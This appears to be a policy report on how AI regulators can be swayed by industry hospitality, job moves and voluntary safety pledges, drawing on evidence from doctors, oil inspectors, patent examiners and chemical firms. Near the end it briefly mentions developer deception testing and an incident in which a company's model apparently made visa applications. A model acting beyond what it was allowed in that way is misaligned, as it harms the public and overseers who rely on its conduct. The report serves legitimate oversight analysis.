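| Worth 6 points less | Under 10% | 48.6% | Almost never |
| All rounds | 34.2% | 67.9% | 21.2% |

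In an experiment where students bought products for a client, a gift worth a tenth of the student's wage doubled the seller's chance of a sale. Students who received a gift chose the giver's product almost half the time even when it was much worse than the alternative. When they bought for themselves, they chose the much worse product less than 5% of the time, with or without a gift. They were more willing to return the favour when someone else paid for it. Regulators are in a similar position, since the public bears most of the harm from a bad decision.

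Almost all the choosers strongly agreed that sellers sent gifts to influence them. On average, they estimated that they had picked the client's preferred product 64.0% of the time, and the true figure was 63.9%. They thought other choosers had done worse. Among those who said the gifts had strongly affected them, two-thirds strongly agreed that they liked the giver better, but only a fifth strongly agreed that they felt obliged to buy. Gifts may therefore work through liking as much as through a sense of debt, although people may be reluctant to admit that they feel indebted.

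This experiment is good evidence that a favour can sway a decision without any sales talk or hope of future reward, but much weaker evidence of how strongly a favour would sway a regulator. The main gift treatment in the working paper had only 24 choosers. They were students with no professional duty to the client and no colleagues reviewing their choices.

### Meals and trips for doctors

The best evidence from working life concerns doctors, because US law requires drug companies to report payments and gifts to them. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covers 279,669 doctors who treated patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, and examines payments connected with four brand-name drugs. About 95% of these payments were meals, worth less than $20 on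 average.

Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug had higher odds of prescribing it over its competitors. The odds were 1.18 times as high for a cholesterol drug and 2.18 times as high for an antidepressant, with two blood pressure drugs in between. The antidepressant accounted for 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so for a typical doctor an increase of that size would raise its share to about 1.3%. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates.

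These figures are correlations, as DeJong and colleagues say. Companies choose which doctors to invite, and may prefer those who already prescribe their drugs. The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* also raises the possibility that doctors who attend sales pitches may already want to change what they prescribe. The payment data cover only the last five months of 2013, but the prescription data cover the whole year, so doctors wrote some of those prescriptions before the meal. Fortune's *A Cheap Lunch From a Pharma Rep Can Influence Doctors' Prescriptions* (2016) reports that the drug industry's trade association disputed the implication that companies were manipulating doctors.

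Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, dealt with much of this problem by comparing each doctor's prescribing after a payment with the same doctor's prescribing just before it. They followed more than 20,000 doctors who gave cancer drugs to Medicare patients between 2014 and 2018. Meals accounted for 97% of the payments, and 90% of the payments were below $35. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4% over the following year. The rise began in the month of the payment and faded within 12 months.

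A doctor's long-standing preference for a drug can't explain a jump in that month, but a doctor who had just become interested in the drug might have invited the salesperson. The meal also came with a presentation, so the 4% is the effect of the whole visit rather than of the food alone. It is still a more believable estimate than the much larger differences in DeJong and colleagues' data, though the two studies cover different drugs and measure different things.

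Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, tracked a hospital pharmacy's use of two intravenous drugs after their makers paid for doctors to attend symposia at holiday resorts. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Large hospitals across the country did not show the same pattern. But the companies chose the guests rather than inviting doctors at random, so interest in the drugs may have led to some of the invitations. The companies also taught the guests about the drugs, and the study measured what the pharmacy supplied, not what each guest prescribed.

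Interviewing the doctors before and after the trips would have missed the change, because most of them believed that such trips would not affect their prescribing. In an earlier survey that Malmendier and Schmidt cite, 39% of trainee doctors thought that gifts influenced their own prescribing, and 84% thought that they influenced other doctors. The students in Munich may have been more honest with themselves because their task had a right answer, whereas a doctor can usually find a medical reason for choosing either drug. Regulators' decisions are more like the doctors', so an official who sincerely says that a dinner made no difference may be wrong.

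### Inspectors who grew up with the industry

People can come to like a company's staff without receiving anything from them. In experiments in 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc found that people rated unfamiliar words, symbols and photographs of faces more favourably the more often they had seen them. An official who meets the same engineers every month also learns about their families and sees how hard they work. This makes it more unpleasant to accuse them of carelessness and easier to accept an innocent explanation.

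Offshore oil inspectors in Louisiana had friends in the industry they inspected and accepted gifts from it. In May 2010 the inspector general of the US Interior Department, its internal watchdog, published an investigation of the Lake Charles office of the Minerals Management Service, the agency that then inspected oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Inspectors there had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sports events from oil and gas companies. The practice was widespread until 2007 but declined sharply after the agency dismissed a regional supervisor that year over a gift from a drilling contractor.

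The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, was most worried about how easily people moved between the agency and the industry. Many of those who exchanged gifts had known one another since childhood. The office's manager told investigators that almost all of his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms.

The investigators found much less about how this affected inspections. One inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while he was negotiating a job with it, and reported no violations. That was a clear conflict of interest, but another inspector might also have reported no violations. A confidential source alleged that company staff filled in inspection forms in pencil and inspectors wrote over them in ink. Investigators examined 556 files and found a small number with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether any were fraudulent.

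The investigation shows how gifts can come to seem normal where the giver is also a neighbour. AI regulators seldom share a home town with the people they oversee, but they may share a university, a former employer or a circle of friends, since few people have the necessary expertise. The investigation can't show that the gifts made inspections more lenient, because it did not compare the violations found by inspectors who took gifts with those found by inspectors who refused them. It also doesn't connect the gifts with the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig a month earlier, because a different office was responsible for inspecting the rig.

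### Deference to experts and famous people

The legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for influence that shapes how regulators see the world without offering them any material reward. In a 2013 chapter on the financial crisis, he argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, or people in their social network. He argued that this helps explain why American regulators so readily believed bankers who said that new financial products made the system safer.

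Cultural capture is difficult to prove. A regulator who agreed with the banks may have done so out of admiration for bankers, or because of economics that was respectable at the time. To tell which, researchers would need to see how regulators responded to the same argument from someone of lower status.

Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named status as a channel of influence and gave examples specific to AI. One said that politicians may echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that industry figures dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and claim that the people who build AI understand it too well to fear it. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

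Deference is often reasonable because the engineers who trained a model usually know more about it than visiting officials do. It becomes a mistake when officials treat success in one field as knowledge of another. The founder of a valuable company may have no special insight into whether its safety tests are adequate, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some of the influential figures whom companies promote may not understand the technology. Officials could ask whether they would accept the same claim, on the same evidence, from an unknown junior engineer.

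### Hope of a later job

An official who might want to work for a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if nobody has mentioned a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

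This is still a correlation, and firms might hire examiners who already shared their view of what deserves a patent. But that would not easily explain why examiners were more lenient in years with more jobs on offer.

The prospect of a private-sector job can also make an official stricter. deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The effect seems to depend on what the future employer wants. Law firms want someone who can win cases, while a company that hires a former regulator for their contacts may prefer someone who has stayed on good terms with everyone.

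### What AI companies offer officials

Documented examples in AI include dinners, cheap access to models and job moves. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke to about 60 members of the House of Representatives and demonstrated ChatGPT at a private dinner in May 2023, the evening before he testified to the Senate. CNBC reported that his openness impressed lawmakers. Two House members arranged the dinner, so it was not a gift from OpenAI, but it gave lawmakers a meal, a demonstration and time with a famous man. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned "salon dinners" as a form of lobbying. One pointed out that a speaking engagement can raise an official's standing without being valuable enough for ethics rules to cover it.

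Companies have also made their models almost free for government staff. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic then offered its Claude models to all three branches of government at the same price. Rules on personal gifts do not apply, because the agency is the customer. Staff who use a model every day may learn more about its weaknesses than they would from any briefing. They may also come to rely on it and be slower to support a rule that could take it away.

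People have moved between government and AI companies in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed CAISI in 2025 and is now CAISSI. She joined Anthropic in 2025, after the institute signed an agreement to test the company's models. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK's AI Security Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs advised him not to lobby the government for either company for two years after leaving office. Neither move is evidence that the hope of a job affected an earlier decision.

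Other moves between government and industry gave companies useful contacts. Wei and colleagues report that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Birhane and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Once known as a critic of the technology industry, he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

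Two of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not yet see such moves as a major problem in AI. But another expected them to become as common as they are in the defence industry, because a company's fortunes could depend on how an agency interprets one line of law.

No published study appears to have measured how meals, travel, access to models or job prospects affect AI regulators' decisions. The evidence from doctors and patent examiners is relevant because they too make technical judgements on other people's behalf, with room for honest disagreement. However, a doctor makes thousands of similar decisions alone, while AI regulators make a few decisions in groups, often watched by journalists and rival companies. That scrutiny may reduce the influence of hospitality. But one swayed decision about a widely used model could matter more than many swayed prescriptions.

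### The case for contact

Keeping officials away from companies would also do harm. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. Inspectors who had worked on oil platforms knew where to look for faults. An engineer with a worrying test result may be more willing to mention it to an official she knows and trusts than to report it on a form, and the official may understand it sooner if they have talked several times before.

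Defenders of drug marketing similarly argue that salespeople tell busy doctors about new treatments, so a rise in prescriptions could mean that more patients are getting the right drug. The Cato Institute complains that researchers have mostly studied situations in which promotion could only do harm. Carey and colleagues tested the argument by checking whether patients lived longer after their doctors received payments. They found no improvement, and could rule out a fall in one-year deaths of more than 0.74 percentage points. Doctors also began giving the drugs to patients who were already less likely to die. The payments seem to have changed doctors' behaviour without doing their patients much good, though some benefits might appear only after the two years that the researchers could observe.

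That result is stronger evidence against sales visits than against contact in general. A salesperson decides what to discuss during a visit, but a regulator meeting a company can set the agenda, bring an independent expert and ask for the raw data. The regulator can get all the benefits of contact without accepting meals from the company.

### Limits, disclosure, rotation and records

Most governments limit the value of gifts. US federal employees can generally accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from one source. Romagnoli gives a limit of $420 a year from one source for local elected officials in California. The average meal in DeJong and colleagues' study would have been within even the $20 federal limit.

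Smaller gifts can be as effective as larger ones. In the Munich experiment, choosers favoured the giver in 68% of cases after the ordinary gift, but in only 50% when the gift was three times as large. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that choosers expected sellers to send the larger gift and so were less grateful for it. DeJong and colleagues found that a more expensive meal was associated with more prescribing of the promoted drug, but companies may buy better meals for doctors who already prescribe their drugs.

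A complete ban would be easier to follow. It would also protect companies that dislike giving gifts, because once gifts are allowed, officials may hold it against a company that doesn't offer them. In the experiment, sellers who could have sent a gift but kept it lost sales even when their product was better. Some evidence suggests that bans work. Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied American teaching hospitals that restricted salespeople's visits and gifts, and compared their doctors with similar doctors elsewhere. The promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by about 1.7 percentage points, from an average of about 19%. The hospitals chose to adopt these policies and often introduced several restrictions at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of banning meals.

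Disclosure is a popular alternative because it forbids nothing. Malmendier and Schmidt found that choosers behaved much as before when clients were told who had sent the gift and what the chooser had picked. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make things worse. In their experiment, some students guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. The average advice was about $16 when advisers earned more for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they earned more for high guesses. When advisers also had to disclose that they profited from high guesses, their average advice rose to about $24. The guessers did not discount it enough and ended up worse off than without disclosure.

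The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. An official who has declared a dinner might also feel that the matter is settled, and a company that begins by admitting its interest may seem more trustworthy than it should. Disclosure is still useful to outsiders. DeJong and colleagues and Carey and colleagues could do their studies only because drug companies had to publish their payments. No comparable requirement covers everything AI companies give to officials.

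Rotation, which means moving officials to a different company after a fixed period, prevents long friendships. Malmendier and Schmidt cite earlier experiments in which bribery fell significantly when officials kept changing partners. But the bribes in those experiments depended on repeated dealings, and in Malmendier and Schmidt's own experiment gifts worked between strangers who never dealt with each other again. Rotation therefore does little about a single generous visit. It also loses knowledge, which is a serious problem in AI, where an agency may have only a few people who understand a developer's systems. An agency could move one member of each team at a time, so that someone always remembers what the company said the year before.

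Recording officials' contacts with companies is a relatively easy safeguard. Senior members of the European Commission publish their meetings with outside groups, which allowed one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees to report that 77% of the members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. This count can show that officials are hearing mostly from one side, but not whether the meetings changed their minds. A more useful record would also list who attended, what the company offered or paid for, what it claimed and which questions it left unanswered. Companies may speak less freely when someone is taking notes, so the agency could keep commercially sensitive parts confidential but let an inspector general read them.

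Agencies could also have the staff who meet a developer every week gather and write up the evidence, and have colleagues who have never met the developer judge whether that evidence supports approving its model. These colleagues would miss some detail, and the write-up might still reflect its writers' sympathies. But they would have to rely on what the developer had shown, without having met its engineers or accepted its hospitality.

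## Voluntary safety commitments and the appearance of cooperation

An official who has never accepted even minor hospitality from a developer may still think well of it because it has signed a public safety commitment. Signing makes a company look cooperative immediately, long before anyone can know whether it will keep the commitment. How much credit it deserves for signing depends largely on whether anyone could detect a breach.

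### What makes a promise checkable

A promise is easier to check, and harder to break quietly, if it has:

- a named act, clear enough that two people with the same facts would agree on whether the company had done it
- a date by which the company will do it
- an observer outside the company who can see whether it did
- a cost to the company if it didn't
- a limit on rewriting the promise later.

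The promise "We will work with experts to keep our models safe" has none of these features. A developer could instead promise to give the UK AI Security Institute two weeks' access to every new model before release, let the institute announce any breach, pay $5 million for each breach, and give a year's notice before changing the terms. That promise has all five features, but the developer could still release a model in which the institute had found a serious problem.

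Companies can keep a vaguely worded promise without doing what most readers would expect. In 2023 several developers promised the White House they would reward outsiders who found flaws in their AI systems. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the wording was so loose that a scheme excluding many issues with models "arguably complies with the commitment".

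Monitoring voluntary commitments is of little use to the public if the monitors don't disclose what they find. At an AI summit in the UK in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the agreed access by late April 2024. The government's testers were in a position to know this, but outsiders learned of it from journalists.

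A company that makes a vague commitment isn't always being evasive. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would matter most a few years later, and several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation. But a company can say who will check its work and when, even if it doesn't yet know which test is right.

### Three promises to governments

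In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Nine more companies joined later. One commitment concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

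In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the companies promised internal safeguards, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

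| | White House, 2023: protect model weights | Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Accord, 2026: use an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named act | Partly. Limit access to staff who need it, and set up a "robust" programme to detect insider threats | Yes, though each company decides what its framework contains | Partly. Have an auditor assess whether controls work "as intended" |
| Date | None, except that the commitments began immediately | February 2025 | None at signing. The companies later agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
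| Observer | None | Anyone who looks for the framework | The auditor, who reports to the board committee |
| Cost for breach | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Limit on rewriting | Companies "intend" to keep the promise until regulation replaces it | None on later changes to the framework | None. The companies will update the standards among themselves |

The commitment on model weights covers fairly specific actions, but they all happen inside the company. The 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose new model merely matched its rivals' had promised nothing about it. That September, eight more companies signed a version that applied to models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed part of this gap.

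The Seoul promise is the easiest of the three to check. Several signatories published nothing by the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft, said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that date too and released a final version in August 2025. Outsiders could notice both lapses without special access because the commitments had dates.

Publishing a framework is the easy part of what companies agreed to in Seoul. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, measures the risk itself and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. It can revise all of these, so an outsider might never be able to show that it had broken the promise.

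The Accord has a similar weakness. Its auditors will assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so weak controls could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law.

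The Accord has since become easier to check. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by then to review compliance.

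None of the three documents sets a penalty, but breaking a promise can still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false safety promise might count as deception. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that they write themselves, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

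Loose wording can weaken even a legal duty. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods.

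### Scoring the promises of 2023

The most thorough study of whether companies kept their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence only in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

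OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, although the published abstract gives 54% and Wang and colleagues' summary on the journal's website gives 52%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but it also reports that none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, which would limit the average to 20.8%.

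Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if it published nothing or if its published evidence was too thin, so a zero does not mean that the company broke its promise. A developer that protected its model weights very well but kept its methods secret would score the same as one that left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

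High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta's work with two child protection organisations, for example, earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

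The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team then discussed the rest. Because researchers who had studied the text closely disagreed on about a quarter of the cases, an official can't safely assume that a company interprets its promise as the government does.

The scores are still useful as a measure of how much evidence companies have offered. Each indicator on protecting model weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves. An official could ask each company, in confidence, for evidence on the indicators where it scored zero.

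Later ratings cover more than the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D-minus. No company received better than a D for its plans to control AI systems far more capable than people.

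Rankings differ because raters look for different things. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the Future of Life Institute's index, published the same month, Google DeepMind came well ahead of Meta. Both organisations rely heavily on what companies publish, so their ratings share some of the limitations of Wang and colleagues' scores. An official would learn more from the marks for a particular practice, and the evidence behind them, than from an overall grade.

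### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic ranked first or second in all these ratings, but it later withdrew one of the strongest promises any developer had made. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without this pledge. It would now consider delaying development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

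Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and a careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that the federal government had not passed the safety laws Anthropic had hoped for.

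Critics replied that the pledge was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive. A company will usually pause anyway if doing so costs it little. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so its strongest argument against the pledge applied then too. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told Time that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment causing alarm.

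A unilateral pause might do little good if rivals carried on, and a company that made the pledge sincerely in 2023 could later change its mind in good faith. But a regulator that had counted on Anthropic to stop in an emergency lost that protection without having a say. The old policy required the board to approve changes and the company to publish them, and Anthropic made this change openly. However, the policy gave nobody outside the company the power to prevent or delay a change.

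The new policy is easier to check in some ways. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, to set public safety goals and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review its reports. Anyone can see whether a report is late. The old pledge depended on whether safeguards were "adequate", which only Anthropic could decide. Officials can therefore see more of what the company is doing, but they no longer have its promise about what it would do in the worst case.

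### Whether joining a scheme shows good character

Governments and companies both treat signed commitments as progress. President Trump described the Accord as "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts developers' voluntary commitments to the White House among the "building blocks" of a national safety framework. OpenAI was arguing for federal rules, so it was not offering the commitments as a substitute for them. But an official might still infer that a company needs less oversight because it has signed several commitments.

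Companies' choices about which commitments to sign give little support to that inference. In November 2026 ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration hosted by the French president. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris Call. These choices may reflect politics and wording more than how careful each company is.

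Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74.4% on their promises to the White House, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. However, membership itself helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. The members are also among the largest developers, with more models to write about and more staff to do the writing. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that joining made them behave better, or that they were more careful to begin with.

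The chemical industry offers a better test, because researchers could compare many firms' promises with their pollution. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies wanted to regain the public's trust. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes, such as those for preventing pollution and handling accidents. For its first years the programme had no independent checks, and the association did not expel companies that broke the codes.

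Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used a federal inventory of toxic releases, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

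If careless firms are more likely than careful ones to join a scheme, membership should make a regulator slightly more suspicious of a firm. Suppose that 60% of careless firms and 40% of careful ones join. A regulator who was 50% confident that a firm was careful should be 40% confident after learning that it joined.

Plants estimate their own releases for the federal inventory, so members would look worse if they reported more honestly. Heavily polluting firms may also have joined because they sincerely wanted help. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in a later study of more than 3,000 plants. They found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

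However, in a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that plants owned by the programme's members had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company and impossible to hide, while a slow release of chemicals mostly harms other people and attracts little attention. This would suggest that voluntary AI schemes work better against failures that would embarrass the developer or cost it money than against harms that fall on others and are hard to trace.

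### Firms that report their own violations

Research on firms that confess to breaking environmental law is more encouraging. Under a 1995 EPA policy, a company that finds a violation, promptly reports it and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious harm do not qualify.

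Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that regulators inspected companies less often after they used this policy, apparently taking the admission of a violation as a sign that a company was policing itself. On average this trust was justified, since the companies went on to improve both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance. The improvement in environmental performance is the more persuasive result, because fewer inspections would by themselves lead to fewer recorded violations.

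Companies may report mainly their minor violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Toffel and Short's results therefore do not show that a company willing to report a late form would also report a dangerous leak.

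Much of the difference between the studies is probably due to what the companies told the regulator and who oversaw them, though the studies also measured different things in different groups of firms. A company that confesses to a violation gives the regulator a specific, unfavourable fact, and the regulator can inspect its plant and prosecute it if the problem continues. Joining a programme such as Responsible Care gives the regulator only a general, favourable promise, and Responsible Care's members answered to a trade association of their peers.

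In another study, published in 2010, Short and Toffel followed American industrial plants covered by clean air law from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through.

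King and Lenox's call for sanctions probably doesn't contradict this, because they were concerned with punishing companies that break a promise, while Short and Toffel's result concerns threats that lead companies to make one. A threatened company may promise whatever will make the threat go away, then do as little as possible. Frequent inspection makes neglect harder to hide, and inspecting competitors reassures a company that it won't lose business by keeping its word.

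AI companies make both kinds of statement. When Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications, it disclosed a specific failure that officials could compare with their own records. That is closer to a confession under the EPA's policy than to a signature on the Accord, and deserves more credit. But a pollution inspector can return to a plant, and officials had no similar way to check Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped. Researchers also have no sample of AI companies comparable to the thousands of chemical plants, so they cannot test whether companies that confess behave better afterwards.

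### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way for regulators to reward cooperation without being exploited. They argued that punishing every breach will make willing companies resentful, so that they do only what the law strictly requires. But if a regulator relies entirely on persuasion, companies will take advantage of it by pretending to cooperate.

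Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is a pyramid of responses. The regulator starts at the bottom with advice and persuasion. If the company does not fix the problem, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the company's licence. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom, partly because everyone would know about the penalties at the top. They also wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, so that a regulator who had grown too friendly with a company could not quietly let it off.

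The EU comes closest to this arrangement for frontier AI. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden. Its AI Office can still demand information from any developer of general-purpose models, signatory or not, and the Commission can fine them. The Accord, by contrast, has very little enforcement behind it. An American official who learns that a signatory has no auditor can complain, but the Accord provides no next step.

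For voluntary commitments to work, the regulator has to find out about breaches. Suppose a developer would save $10 million by skipping safeguards it had promised, and would lose $50 million if the regulator found out. If the regulator detects only 10% of breaches, the developer's expected loss is $5 million, so it gains by breaking its promise. If the regulator detects 60%, the expected loss is $30 million, and the developer does better to keep its promise.

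Poor detection also leads the regulator to trust the wrong companies. Suppose half of all developers keep their promises and the other half break them every year. If the regulator detects 60% of breaches, then after five years without finding a breach by a developer, it can be about 99% confident that the developer keeps its promises. If it detects 10%, it should be only about 63% confident. A regulator that treated a clean record as equally good in both cases would reward many developers for breaking their promises without getting caught.

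Most promises AI developers make concern what they do inside their own systems, so a regulator might never discover that a company skipped a test or gave too many employees access to a model's weights. In September 2026, some developers promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. If they keep it, this promise could therefore matter more than the Accord.

A regulator that moves up the pyramid one step at a time also assumes that the first breach will be survivable. The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that gradual escalation may be unsuitable where the risk is catastrophic. For a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator might reasonably start higher, by requiring proof before release that safeguards work, and keep persuasion for matters such as late reports. It could still reward cooperative developers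 with faster reviews or less paperwork, as long as it kept inspecting them often enough to know they deserved it.

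## Test results and incident reports written by the developer

A regulator checking whether a developer has kept its promises usually has to read the developer's own documents. For an AI model, the main documents are the system card, which describes the model's tests, safeguards and known risks, and the incident report, which the developer writes after something goes wrong. Both can be accurate and still omit the information a regulator most needs.

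### From test to regulator

Before a regulator sees a test result, the developer has chosen which tests to run, how hard to look for failures, what result would count as dangerous, how to word the findings, what to leave out and when to publish. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and outside testers' statements about the model together show how much of this a reader can check.

| Choice | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
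|---|---|---|
| Tests | Results include Apollo's deception tests and a simulation built from real coding tasks | Whether OpenAI ran other tests that went worse |
| Effort | Apollo had three days | How long OpenAI's own staff looked for failures, and what they tried |
| Threshold | OpenAI publishes the danger levels it uses | Whether it measured the model well enough to assign the right level |
| Wording | Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" | What changed before release |
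| Omissions | Very little, unless an outsider finds a failure that the card doesn't mention | Discarded runs and failures that nobody wrote up |
| Date | The card came out with the model, and OpenAI corrected some health results within four weeks | When OpenAI first noticed the mistake |

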